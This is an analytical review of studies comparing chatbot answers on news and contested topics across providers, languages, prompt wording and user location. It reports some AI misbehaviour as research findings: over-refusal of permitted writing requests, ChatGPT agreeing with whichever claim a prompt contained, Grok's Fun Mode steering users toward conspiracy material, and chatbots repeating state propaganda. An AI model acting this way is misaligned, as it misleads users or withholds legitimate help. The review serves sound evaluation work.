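The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran its test in May and June 2025 with 22 organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. They asked the free versions of the four chatbots the same 30 core questions, translated where necessary. Some questions were factual, such as how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, and others were contested, such as whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 76% of those from Gemini, 37% from Copilot, 36% from ChatGPT and 30% from Perplexity. The share also ranged from 26% to 67% across sets of ratings from different organisations and languages.

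The 46-point gap between chatbots is better evidence than the 41-point gap between sets of ratings. Each organisation's journalists judged all four chatbots, so an unusually strict newsroom would raise all four scores and leave the differences between them much the same. The gaps between organisations could reflect the language, the country or the strictness of the journalists. Chance alone would also produce a spread of perhaps 15 to 20 points across 23 sets of only about 120 answers each. The EBU warns that it did not design the study to compare countries or languages.

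Most of the gap between providers comes from Gemini's handling of sources. Journalists found significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for each of the other two. The prompts may have contributed, because each began by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Gemini often attributed claims to the broadcaster without linking to any of its pages, and the EBU thinks this may have been a response to the instruction. If so, a plainer prompt would have narrowed the gap. Gemini's performance also varied by place. In the BBC's ratings, around half of its answers had a significant problem, compared with around a third for the other three chatbots.

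For contested questions, a more relevant rating is whether an answer separated opinion from fact. The choice of chatbot hardly affected this rating. Journalists found significant problems of this kind in 6–8% of each chatbot's answers, while the figures for the 23 sets of ratings ranged from 1% to 17%. The question made a large difference to the content of the answers. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about the World Cup, 40% about Orbán and 48% about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

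One of the EBU's examples shows how easily a comparison can mix up causes. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada, in French, that the trade war mainly targeted Canada and Mexico. Perplexity told the Belgian broadcaster VRT, in Dutch, that it mainly targeted the European Union. The EBU presents these answers as different facts for different users. But the company, the language, the country and the broadcaster named in the prompt all differed, so any of them could have led to the different answers.

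A more recent test found a bigger gap between chatbots than between languages. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, spent two weeks turning each day's BBC reporting in six languages into multiple-choice questions. They put all 2,100 questions to six models with web search switched on. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Average accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other five languages.

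However, GPT-4o mini is an older, smaller model, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 85.0%. The 16-point gap between the two is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and the best model from any other company. An apparent difference between providers can therefore depend on which of a company's models the researchers tested. Without GPT-4o mini, the remaining models differ by about 11 points, roughly as much as Hindi differs from the other languages.

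The study's questions were factual rather than contested, and each language had its own set. All the questions came from BBC articles, which favours any company with better access to the BBC's site. But the study suggests why results differed between providers and between languages. More than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong source or failing to find a relevant one. Models asked about the same events relied on different groups of sources, and when they answered in Hindi they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The search system a provider attaches to its model can therefore affect both how the product compares with its rivals and how well it works in each language.

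Suzgun and colleagues also added small false details to some of the questions. Models' scores fell from between 88% and 96% on well-formed questions to between 19% and 70% on these, so the gap between the highest and lowest grew from 8 points to 51. In the LGBTIQ+ search audit, search engines also differed little on neutral queries and much more on hostile ones. Tests that use only well-formed, neutral prompts may therefore underestimate how much the provider matters to people who ask in other ways.

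### Slant and balance

On contested questions, people worry about more than accuracy. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, 2026) reports expert ratings of descriptions that eight free chatbots wrote in 2025. The descriptions covered sensitive topics in 15 countries, including LGBTQ+ rights in Egypt, the caste system in India and immigration in the UK. The experts scored each description from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone.

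The chatbots' overall averages ranged from 3.63 for Meta AI to 4.59 for Grok, a gap of nearly a full point, while the countries' averages differed by roughly half a point. But on neutrality, the country averages ranged from 3.75 to 4.69, about as wide as the overall gap between chatbots. Each country also had its own topics, such as the National Health Service in the UK and the military dictatorship in Argentina, so a lower mark for Argentina may mean that the dictatorship is harder to describe than a health service, whatever country the user is in. The evaluators asked questions in English and local languages, but Dragomir does not report the marks by language.

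All eight chatbots tended to be strongest on countries and topics with plenty of English-language coverage and weaker on subjects such as the conflict in West Papua, where much of the documentation is local. This weakness is common to the whole industry, so comparing providers would not reveal it, even though it affects what every user reads.

The clearest evidence of political differences between providers comes from *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026 by Forum AI, an American startup that evaluates chatbots. Forum AI put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and almost a quarter of the answers failed a test of neutrality. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times. Grok's leaned right about 4 times as often as left. These ratios show the direction of each chatbot's failures but not their frequency, so a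 chatbot that rarely failed could still have a lopsided ratio.

Forum AI also asked the chatbots about two opposing claims, that voter ID laws "protect democracy" and that they "threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with whichever claim the prompt contained. Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both claims without endorsing either. A single pair of prompts is weak evidence of how the chatbots usually behave, but it shows why averaging the effect of wording across providers could be misleading, since the change in wording reversed ChatGPT's answer but not Grok's.

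The closest match to the search audit's measure is the kind of source each chatbot cited. On foreign policy, 51% of ChatGPT's answers and 44% of Grok's cited at least one outlet controlled by a foreign state, such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT, compared with 35% across all four chatbots. Citing such an outlet can be appropriate when an answer needs to report what a government claims. But ChatGPT also cited RT on why the American left criticises Donald Trump.

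Forum AI graded the answers with AI judges, which agreed with its expert panel 86% of the time. That is probably good enough to detect large differences, but errors in the other 14% could favour one company if the judges share its political assumptions. Anthropic responded to the results by asking to review the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Forum AI did not compare languages or countries, so its results cannot show whether the provider matters more than either.

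FitzGerald and colleagues compared how chatbots from different providers answered differently worded questions about conspiracy theories, though only in English. Perplexity most consistently corrected false claims and pointed to reliable sources. Grok often presented the conspiracy theory alongside the official account as if both deserved consideration. The wording made little difference. Chatbots countered the theory with facts in 78% of answers to leading questions, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?", and in 73% of answers to neutral ones.

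This seems to conflict with the false-premise test by Suzgun and colleagues, where a small change to the question made the answers much worse. A possible explanation is that a blatantly leading question signals a conspiracy theory, while a slightly wrong detail in a question about the news gives the chatbot no such cue.

The topic mattered too, as every chatbot was more willing to entertain theories about the Kennedy assassination than about 9/11 or Barack Obama's birth certificate. FitzGerald and colleagues think companies pay particular attention to racism, national traumas such as 9/11 and well-established political issues such as Obama's birth certificate when they design safeguards.

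### Comparing the gaps

| Study | What it measured | Range across chatbots | Range across languages, countries or wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues | Election prompts blocked | Very few to 98% | 20% to 96% by language (Copilot, US election) |
| EBU | Answers with a significant problem | 30% to 76% | 26% to 67% by organisation and language |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Correct answers | 69% to 96% | 79% to 91% by language |
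| Dragomir | Experts' marks out of 5 | 3.63 to 4.59 | About half a point by country |
| Forum AI | Answers with a factual error | 9% to 43% | Not compared |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | Answers countering the theory | Large, but with no overall figure | 73% to 78% by wording |

In the four studies that allow the comparison, the range across chatbots is wider than the range across languages or countries. But the range across chatbots depends heavily on the extremes. Without Gemini, it would be 7 points in the EBU study, and without GPT-4o mini, it would be 11 points in the study by Suzgun and colleagues. Both are smaller than the range across languages or organisations in the same study. Most of these studies also used some different questions or judges for each country or language, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of language or location.

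The companies' ranking also changes from study to study. Gemini had by far the most problems in the EBU's 2025 test, but a newer Gemini model scored highest on the BBC questions in February 2026. ChatGPT made the fewest factual errors in Forum AI's test, with inaccuracies in about 9% of its answers, yet OpenAI's models had the two lowest scores on the BBC questions. Grok scored highest with Dragomir's experts but made the most errors in Forum AI's test. Some of this is due to new models, and some to the tasks, since a chatbot can describe a country's institutions well and still get recent figures wrong. The results support the claim that the choice of product matters for a particular task at a particular time, but give much less support to the claim that one company's chatbot is generally more reliable than another's.

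### When a provider changes its product

Companies' products differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which of a company's decisions caused a difference in answers. Comparing one product before and after a change is more informative. Researchers call this a natural experiment when someone else makes the change for reasons unrelated to the research. Such a comparison is less secure than a fully controlled test because news and web pages may change over the same period.

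Grok allows a simple comparison of this kind because in 2024 users could switch the same model, Grok-2 Mini, into a "Fun Mode" that xAI described as edgy. FitzGerald and colleagues sent their questions to both versions. The ordinary version often countered conspiracy theories with facts, while Fun Mode more often made light of the subject, avoided taking a position and directed users to material that promoted the theory. When asked whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election, Grok in Fun Mode joked that the truth was as elusive as dark matter. The paper prints the same answer about 9/11 as an example of both modes, so the evidence for the contrast comes from the coding of all the answers, not from the quotations. xAI removed the switch in December 2024, but users could still turn the mode on by asking for it.

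A change to a chatbot can also affect its answers on unrelated subjects. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to harmless questions about other things. xAI said someone had altered the chatbot's system prompt without authorisation. No change in the users' questions or locations could explain this, so the incident is good evidence that a short instruction from within the company can alter answers on a contested subject for many users at once. It does not show how much of the ordinary difference between Grok and other chatbots comes from such instructions.

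Microsoft's changes to Copilot provide the best measurements. In spring 2024, researchers and the Dutch television programme *Nieuwsuur* showed that Copilot would help write propaganda for the European election. Microsoft promised safeguards and apparently introduced its filter for election prompts that May.

Three months after their first tests, Stanusch and colleagues repeated 50 prompts about the EU election in English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian. The share that Copilot blocked had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and was now roughly 30% in all four languages. Drops that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Microsoft had not explained the change, and the researchers found it only because they repeated the test.

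The first test alone would suggest that the language of the prompt had a very large effect on Copilot's refusals, but there was almost no effect in these four languages in the repeat. The difference between languages in the first test was real, but it depended on how Microsoft had set up its filter at the time.

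## The case that language and wording matter more

For a few months in 2024, language seemed to decide whether Copilot's filter let users get an answer. Language can also change what the answer contains. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a crossed design, which most chatbot comparisons lack. The study gave 11 models from nine developers the same writing tasks on 14 topics in 16 languages and collected about 74,000 passages. By the study's measure, the language of the prompt matters about five times as much as the choice of model.

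### Placing a neutral text between two arguments

A scale designed for American politics may not suit texts in Thai or Swahili. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore had each model write its own reference points. They call each combination of one model, one language and one topic a cell, which gives 11 × 16 × 14 = 2,464 cells. For each cell, they did the following:

1. They had the model write ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to neutral requests, all prompted in the same language. One of the prompts for the case for was "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies."
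2. They used a different prompt for each of the 30 passages. They built the prompts from five sentence frames, five aspects of the topic and five words that set the stance, such as "supporting" or "defending". This makes 125 possible prompts for each kind of passage, from which they drew ten at random.
3. They used three separate programs to turn every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Passages with similar content get similar numbers.
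4. They trained a simple statistical classifier to tell the embeddings of the ten passages for the position from those of the ten against it.
5. They ran the classifier on the neutral passages. For each one, it estimated the probability *P* that the passage belonged with the case for, which they converted into a score of 2*P* − 1.

A neutral passage that resembles both sides equally has a probability of 0.5 and scores 0. One with a probability of 0.7 scores 0.4, which puts it somewhat closer to the case in favor. The researchers put the scores from the three programs on a common scale and averaged them. The mean over the ten neutral passages is the cell's neutral point.

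A Greek text by Claude is thus compared only with other Greek texts by Claude. Swapping which side counts as "for" reverses every score on the topic but leaves the spread unchanged. But the score shows only where a neutral text lies between the model's own two arguments, so it cannot show whether one model is further left than another.

### What moved the neutral point

The researchers then divided the variance of the scores among model, language, topic and their interactions. "Systematic" variance is everything except the differences between passages with the same model, language and topic.

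| Source | Share of all variance | Share of systematic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Language, differing by topic | 6.4% | 54% |
| Language alone | 1.0% | 8% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model alone | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| Model, differing by language, topic or both | 1.4% | 12% |
| Differences within cells | 88.0% | – |

The two language rows add up to 62% of the systematic variance, compared with 12% for everything involving the model. Most of the language effect is an interaction with topic, because no language leans the same way on every topic. Compared with the average language, English prompts produced neutral texts that were closer to the "for" case on democracy and to the "against" case on immigration and healthcare. The widest gap was between Arabic and Japanese on democracy. The researchers expected language to matter more on topics involving values than on technical ones, but found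 no clear difference.

The pattern was similar across companies. When the researchers predicted each model's scores by language and topic from the average of the other ten models, the correlation averaged 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match. They estimate that it would be about 0.9 without the noise from basing each score on only ten passages. Someone who switches to another company's model will therefore probably find similar differences between languages. The size of the effect varied, however. Language accounted for 5.0% of the variance in Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 12.6% in Solar Pro 3, from the South Korean company Upstage.

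The source of the pattern is less clear. The researchers compared it with survey data on the values of each language's speakers and found no reliable match on any of 11 topics. But with only 16 languages, they could easily have missed a real match.

All of this concerns the 12% of the variance that is systematic. The other 88% lies between the ten neutral passages in each cell. Randomness in text generation explains little of it. When the researchers regenerated five models' neutral passages with the randomness set to zero, the share within cells fell only from 87.3% to 86.8%. They conclude that the differences come mainly from the prompts, and that a single answer is a poor guide to a model's position.

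However, the 88% does not measure the effect of small changes in wording, because the prompts also differ in genre and topic, from a news article about border security to an editorial about the labour market. Classifier errors on individual passages add to the variation. Every model received the same prompts, but effects common to all the models explain at most 45% of the variation within cells. Some of the rest may come from models responding differently to the same prompt. That would be an influence of the provider, but the study can't separate it from error because each model answered each prompt only once.

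### How well the language result holds up

To check the classifier, the researchers had three people rate neutral passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian without seeing its scores. For single passages, the ratings and scores correlated at only 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between the two people who rated the English passages. For topic averages, the correlation was 0.51 to 0.77, so the classifier is more reliable for groups of texts than for individual ones. But the ratings test whether it ranks topics correctly within a language, while the main result concerns differences between languages on the same topic.

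Language still mattered more than the model when the researchers used another type of classifier, relied on a single embedding program or dropped the cells in which a model had refused a request.

Translation is a bigger problem because the study used only one translation, by Claude Opus 4.7, of the 1,770 short phrases that make up the prompts. If the Japanese word chosen for "regarding" sounded slightly critical, the answers of all 11 models might shift together, and the shift would look like an effect of Japanese. An independent AI judge gave 88.9% of the phrases its top mark for equivalence to the English, but flagged 29 of the 225 stance words as possibly too positive or too negative.

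To estimate how much word choice could matter, the researchers compared prompts that used different stance words from the same set. Changing the word moved the neutral point by 0.163, while changing the language moved it by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085. They argue that a new translation could account for the whole language effect only if it did considerably more than swap synonyms. That is reasonable, but a new translation might well do more, because it would also change the sentence frames and topic phrases. The researchers say that only a second, independent translation could separate the effect of a language from the effect of the particular words used.

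The random choice of prompts may also have inflated the language effect. Each language had its own ten prompts on each topic, and every model received those same ten. If the German prompts on immigration happened to focus on security and the French ones on the labour market, the gap would count as a language effect and appear in every model. The researchers adjusted for the aspects of each topic and found almost no change, but aspects explain only a small part of the differences between prompts.

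The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of the size of this problem. If effects common to all the models make up 45% of the variation within cells, they account for about 40% of all variance. Averaging over ten prompts leaves a tenth of that, or four percentage points. Language accounts for 7.4 points, so chance could be responsible for about half of them. In that case, language would still account for more variance than the model, which accounts for 1.4 points, but only two to three times as much instead of five times.

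By a second measure in the same study, the choice of model matters much more. An AI judge compared the passages for and against each position and assessed whether the model had helped equally with both. It found equal treatment in 98.8% of pairs from Mistral Large and 69.2% from Aya Expanse, a model from the Canadian company Cohere. Switching from Aya Expanse to Mistral Large would therefore remove nearly all the unequal treatment, although the researchers conclude that switching models does not remove the problem. All the models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini refused 366 of 6,720 requests, while Mistral Large and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. More than two-thirds of the refused requests were to argue against a position.

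### How alike the models are

If models from different companies write much the same things, the choice of provider can have only a limited effect. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found that different models' texts in English were very similar. They took 212 political issues and thousands of templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots. In November 2024, they inserted each issue into 1,000 templates and gave the resulting prompts to eight models: two versions of Meta's Llama, three of Alibaba's Qwen, two of the open-source OLMo, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. An AI classifier then sorted the texts into five stances, from entirely positive to entirely negative, with a separate category for refusals.

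The researchers compared pairs of models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two models produce the same mix of stances on an issue and 1 if their mixes have nothing in common. The least similar pair had an average divergence of only 0.02 across all the issues. This is low but not negligible. If one model wrote equal numbers of positive and negative texts on an issue and another wrote two positive texts for every negative one, their divergence would be about 0.02.

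The models differed most on two issues, both about Chinese politics. Qwen, the only model developed mainly in China, was often neutral about China's internet restrictions and usually positive about its political system, while the others were more negative. The test did not include Claude, Gemini or Grok. Two models can also take the same stance but give different reasons for it.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues made the broader claim that language models are converging on the same ideas in open-ended writing. They asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. They also used embeddings to measure the similarity of answers to the same prompt, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Even with a setting meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs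 scored above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same prompt will be fairly similar. Jiang and colleagues had compared such pairs with answers to unrelated prompts, which have almost nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared them with pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20% to 32% of these pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8. The original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. But nobody has collected a matching set of human answers, so it isn't known whether the models' answers are more alike than people's would be.

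One of the original figures also suggests that the choice of model still matters. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight of the 25 models. Fifty answers picked at random would come from about 22, so answers from the same model tend to resemble one another. Metaphors about time also have little to do with contested social questions, for which IssueBench is much better evidence.

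### The same question in another language

Tests of working chatbots also find that language changes the answers, though not always more than the choice of company does. In the NewsGuard study *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) asked 11 chatbots about ten false claims favourable to China, in English and Mandarin. For each claim, they used one neutral question and one that assumed the claim was true. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 24% of their English answers and 33% of their Mandarin ones. They also used stock phrases from Chinese propaganda in 7% of English answers and 18% of Mandarin ones.

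The difference between companies was three times as large as the difference between languages. Across both languages, ChatGPT repeated false claims in 13% of its answers and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 40%. Eight chatbots did worse in Mandarin, while three, including ChatGPT and Gemini, did worse in English. The figures for individual chatbots are imprecise because each gave only 20 of these answers per language. For example, Meta AI's rise from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin was a difference of three wrong answers.

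Lin and Blachez attribute the language gap to the sources available in each language. In English, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese people had signed a petition to impeach their president. In Mandarin, it said they had, citing Xinhua, China's state news agency. If poor sources are the cause, the gap could widen or narrow as search results change, even if the companies don't change their models.

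A weakness in one language can affect every company's models at once. All six models that Suzgun and colleagues tested on BBC news did worst in Hindi, and models from different companies often made the same mistakes. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, but English-language sources put the figure at 10% to 12%, so a model that found those sources would give the wrong answer. BBC Hindi's greater emphasis on local news explains part of the lower accuracy. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would see.

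Shifts are smaller on political questionnaires. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight Gemma and Qwen models the 62 statements of the Political Compass test in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of language, instructions and answer format. Changing the language often shifted a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points on axes that run from −10 to 10. Changing the instructions or answer format also shifted it. With the answer options in their standard order, a model that always chose the first one would score 4.36 points towards authoritarianism. Debevc and colleagues corrected for this by varying the order, but they do not take the language shifts as proof that models reason differently in each language.

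On Taiwan's status, the provider can matter far more than the language. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages, while Alibaba's Qwen3 Max passed none in either. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese but only one in English, although one would expect it to do worse in Chinese if Chinese-language sources were the only cause of the failures.

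Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scored the answers personally. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty, so the scores measure agreement with one side of the dispute. The paper says that 15 of the 17 models showed a language bias, yet at least four scored the same in both languages. Even so, the gap between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 Max is too large for a few doubtful marks to explain.

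Several of these tests, including IssueBench, find the largest differences between providers on questions about China. The multilingual study covered general topics such as democracy, immigration and public transport, but not the claims of any particular government. This may be one reason the choice of model made so little difference in that study.

### Neutral and slanted wording

Wording has its largest effects when people ask a chatbot to write something for them. Röttger and colleagues gave each model every issue in three versions, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". GPT-4o mini wrote mostly negative texts on 44 of the 212 issues with neutral wording and on 197 with negative wording. The eight models differed far less from one another. With neutral wording, each wrote mostly negative texts on between 31 and 44 issues.

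That comparison overstates the importance of wording, because someone who asks for a text about capitalism being bad presumably wants a negative one. The cases where models failed to follow the slant are more revealing, because they show that a model's defaults limit how far the user's wording can move it. GPT-4o mini took the requested side on 93% of issues with negative wording and 79% with positive wording, while the smallest Qwen and OLMo models did so on about 60%. The more positively GPT-4o mini wrote about an issue by default, the harder it was to make it write negatively. On many issues it took the requested side but added points for the other one.

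Unlike a writing request, a question does not oblige the model to take the user's side. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them disputes in Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. They asked each question directly, in three paraphrases, and took the majority answer as the model's stance. They then tested four changes to the prompt: adding a short argument against the model's stance, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the question (asking whether Russia was "unjustified" instead of "justified", for example), and translating it into the languages of the countries concerned.

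In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, none of these changes altered the stance. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on only five issues, while Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old model, changed on 19. The other seven models changed on between nine and 13.

Alali and colleagues consider translation the most effective of the four changes. Two of the models could not answer the translated questions, and only 18 of the issues were suitable for translation, so the raw counts are not directly comparable. The table gives rates for the other seven models.

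| Change to the prompt | Stances changed | Stances tested | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 30 | 126 | 24% |
| Argument for the opposite side | 27 | 168 | 16% |
| Arguments for both sides | 25 | 168 | 15% |
| Reversed question | 15 | 168 | 9% |

Translation ranks first here too, but the comparison favoured it in some ways. On seven of the issues, the researchers tried two languages and counted a change in either. Those issues were disputes between countries with different languages, and texts in each language are likely to favour that country's side. In 18 of the 49 cases, the model's stance differed between the two languages. For example, GPT-4o mini's answers supported Greece over the Aegean islands when the question was in Greek and Turkey when it was in Turkish. Translation might change answers much less on an issue such as abortion, which divides people who speak the same language.

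The issue also mattered. No change to the prompt altered any model's position on whether Palestinians are oppressed or whether the 2017 blockade of Qatar was justified. On China's treatment of minorities, its conduct in Xinjiang and its claims in the South China Sea, DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side when asked directly, and the other eight models took the opposite side. Neutrality could be less stable than a firm position. OpenAI's o3-mini was the only model that took no side on Kashmir when asked directly, but it took a side after each of the four changes to the prompt.

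## How far the user's location and profile change the answer

Suppose a woman in Berlin tells a chatbot that she is moving to Vienna, then asks it in Turkish about protest laws in Thailand. Researchers have used "location" to mean each of four places in this example. Berlin is the location of her network address, which search audits call the vantage point. Vienna is a place she has stated, Turkey is the place her language suggests, and Thailand is the country she is asking about. The chatbot's answer may depend on any of them, so a study that varies only one cannot measure the effects of the others.

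Search audits mostly varied the network address and usually found small effects. A further reason to expect small effects with chatbots is that a language model receives only text, so the network address can change its answer only if the provider's systems act on it. They might, for example, block a country, apply a stricter filter there or pass the user's country to a search engine.

### Moderation from 12 countries

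In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested whether a user's network address changes chatbots' replies. They collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models, using 1,118 sensitive prompts across 13 languages and 12 countries. Their abstract reports that moderation differed by up to 60% across locations.

About half the prompts concerned politics in one of the 12 countries. The rest covered religion, sexuality, hate speech and generally dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb. The researchers reached eight models through their APIs and used virtual private networks (VPNs), which relay traffic through a computer in another country. They ran seven others, and a second copy of DeepSeek's model, on their own servers, where the user's network address cannot affect the answers.

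They counted outright refusals and also "soft" moderation, which includes evasions, heavy disclaimers and partial or false answers. Soft moderation even included Gemini's reply that it strongly disagreed with a prompt calling gay people a burden on society, so the rates overstate how often a chatbot withheld information.

The abstract illustrates the 60% figure by comparing languages, not locations. Averaged over all locations, soft moderation affected 14.3% of replies to German prompts and 24.9% of replies to Zulu prompts. These numbers do not give 60% either, since the Zulu rate is 74% higher than the German rate, and the German rate is 43% lower than the Zulu rate. The paper does not show how the researchers calculated 60%. German prompts also drew the most outright refusals, so the rates are closer when both kinds of moderation are counted, at 27.6% for German and 33.8% for Zulu.

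The overall rates allow a better comparison.

| What varied | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 20.6% (GPT-4.1) | 38.4% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 17.8 points |
| Language | 22.4% (Portuguese) | 33.8% (Zulu) | 11.4 points |
| Network location | Average of 29.8% | 33.0% (Russia) | 3.2 points above average |

The paper puts Russia 2.37 standard deviations above the average. One standard deviation, roughly how far a typical country lies from the average, is therefore only about 1.4 points. On this measure, the choice of model mattered most, followed by language, and network location mattered much less than either.

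Even Russia's slightly higher moderation rate may reflect which models were available there rather than how they treat Russian users. Only three of the eight online models (DeepSeek, Grok and Claude) answered from a Russian address. Claude, which had the highest overall moderation rate at 38.4%, therefore made up a third of the Russian average but only an eighth of the average in countries where all eight models worked. DeepSeek's overall rate was about 30%. If Grok's was also about 30%, the three would average about 33% even if none of them treated Russian users differently. The paper describes no adjustment for the missing models.

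Comparing a single model across countries avoids the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over 50% of replies to prompts about German politics when the address was in India, about 35% when it was in Germany and 29% when it was in Brazil. This is the study's best evidence that the network address matters, but the researchers picked this extreme case from many combinations of model and subject. For each subject, they sent ten fixed prompts and drew up to ten more at random, so the prompts may have differed between countries. They also sent each prompt only once and took about three months to collect the replies, so chance or changes to the model could have contributed to the differences.

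The network address most clearly affected which providers a user could reach. From Cuba and Iran, only DeepSeek worked, because the other companies' APIs returned a message that the country was not served.

### Which sources a chatbot finds

Location can matter more when a chatbot searches the web. In October 2026, Chen and Koudas asked small versions of ChatGPT and Gemini 300 English questions about everyday commercial subjects (*Location, Location, Generation*, 2026). A hundred were requests for something nearby, such as a plumber, a hundred had answers that depend on location, such as the sales tax on a car, and a hundred were unrelated to location, such as "best robot vacuum".

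Chen and Koudas varied the declared location and the network address separately. OpenAI's API lets an app declare roughly where its user is, so they declared 19 different cities to ChatGPT from a fixed network address. They then declared no location and sent the questions to both chatbots from network addresses in Canada, New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They sent every request twice to measure how much the sources changed by chance.

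Their index is the overlap in sources between two identical requests minus the overlap between requests from different places. If identical requests share 40% of their sources and requests from two countries share 17%, the index is 0.23. An index of zero means that location has no effect beyond chance.

| Comparison | Something nearby | Answer depends on place | Not local |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, stated places in two US cities | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
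| ChatGPT, stated places in two countries | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT, network addresses in two countries | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini, network addresses in two countries | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

ChatGPT responded to the stated location but not to the network address. Gemini did the reverse, and only the country of the address made a difference. Its sources differed no more between New York and Los Angeles than between two identical requests. An auditor who changed only the network address would have concluded that location matters a great deal for Gemini and not at all for ChatGPT.

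The user's stated location affected ChatGPT's sources in two ways. The model added it to every search for something nearby, turning "credit unions in my area" into a search for credit unions in Boise, Idaho. The search service behind the model also adjusted its results to the location. The sources still differed when neither of two searches named a place, with an index of 0.17. For example, ChatGPT cited a university in neighbouring Oregon when a user in Boise asked when to plant tomatoes.

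None of the questions was about a contested social issue, but the distinction between local and non-local questions probably carries over. Whether abortion is legal depends on the place, unlike whether it is wrong. If ChatGPT treats these questions as it treated the commercial ones, changing the stated place would change its sources on the legal question but barely change them on the moral one. Gemini's sources could change on both.

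Leaving out the location does not produce a neutral test. When no location was given, ChatGPT often asked for a postcode if the question was about something nearby, and when it did search, it relied mostly on national American sources. Gemini used the country of the researchers' internet connection. Suzgun and colleagues sent all their BBC questions from the United States, so Gemini may have treated them as American users in every language.

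The results for ChatGPT may also differ in the consumer app, which does use the network address to estimate where the user is.

### Whether an AI answer appears at all

Google's AI Overviews, the language-model summaries shown above ordinary search results, show a similar contrast between cities and countries. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) sent 528 queries about pregnancy and baby care from five simulated US cities in September 2024. Overviews appeared for 90.7% to 92.6% of the queries, depending on the city. Because Google often rewords an overview when a search is repeated, the researchers had people judge whether the answers to 100 of the queries agreed in substance. The researchers found no significant difference between cities.

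Hu and colleagues gave the browser false coordinates because their manual checks suggested that proxies and VPNs may not reliably change the location Google uses. Any test that relies on VPNs could have the same problem. In the study of 12 countries, however, the companies' blocks took effect, so at least those companies' systems placed the addresses in the intended countries.

Whether Google shows an AI answer at all can depend on the user's country. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, sent Google 11,372 real English queries, with the location set to each of 243 countries and territories in turn. In late 2025, AI Overviews appeared in 229 of those places. The exceptions included France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba. In Switzerland, by contrast, the same queries brought up an overview more than half the time.

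The researchers then tested how well the user's country, the style of the query and its topic predicted whether an overview would appear. Country was the best predictor, largely because Google had launched the feature in some places and not in others. In most countries that had it, the rate was between 55% and 70%, but it was only 7.4% in Iceland and 8.3% in Somalia. Style was the second-best predictor, ahead of topic. Questions brought up an overview 60% of the time, compared with 12% for searches for a particular website.

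This location effect results from a decision by the provider, as do the blocks on Cuba and Iran, but a calculation of each factor's share of variance would attribute it to the country. An audit of Google alone also could not show whether a French user would get an AI answer from a rival provider.

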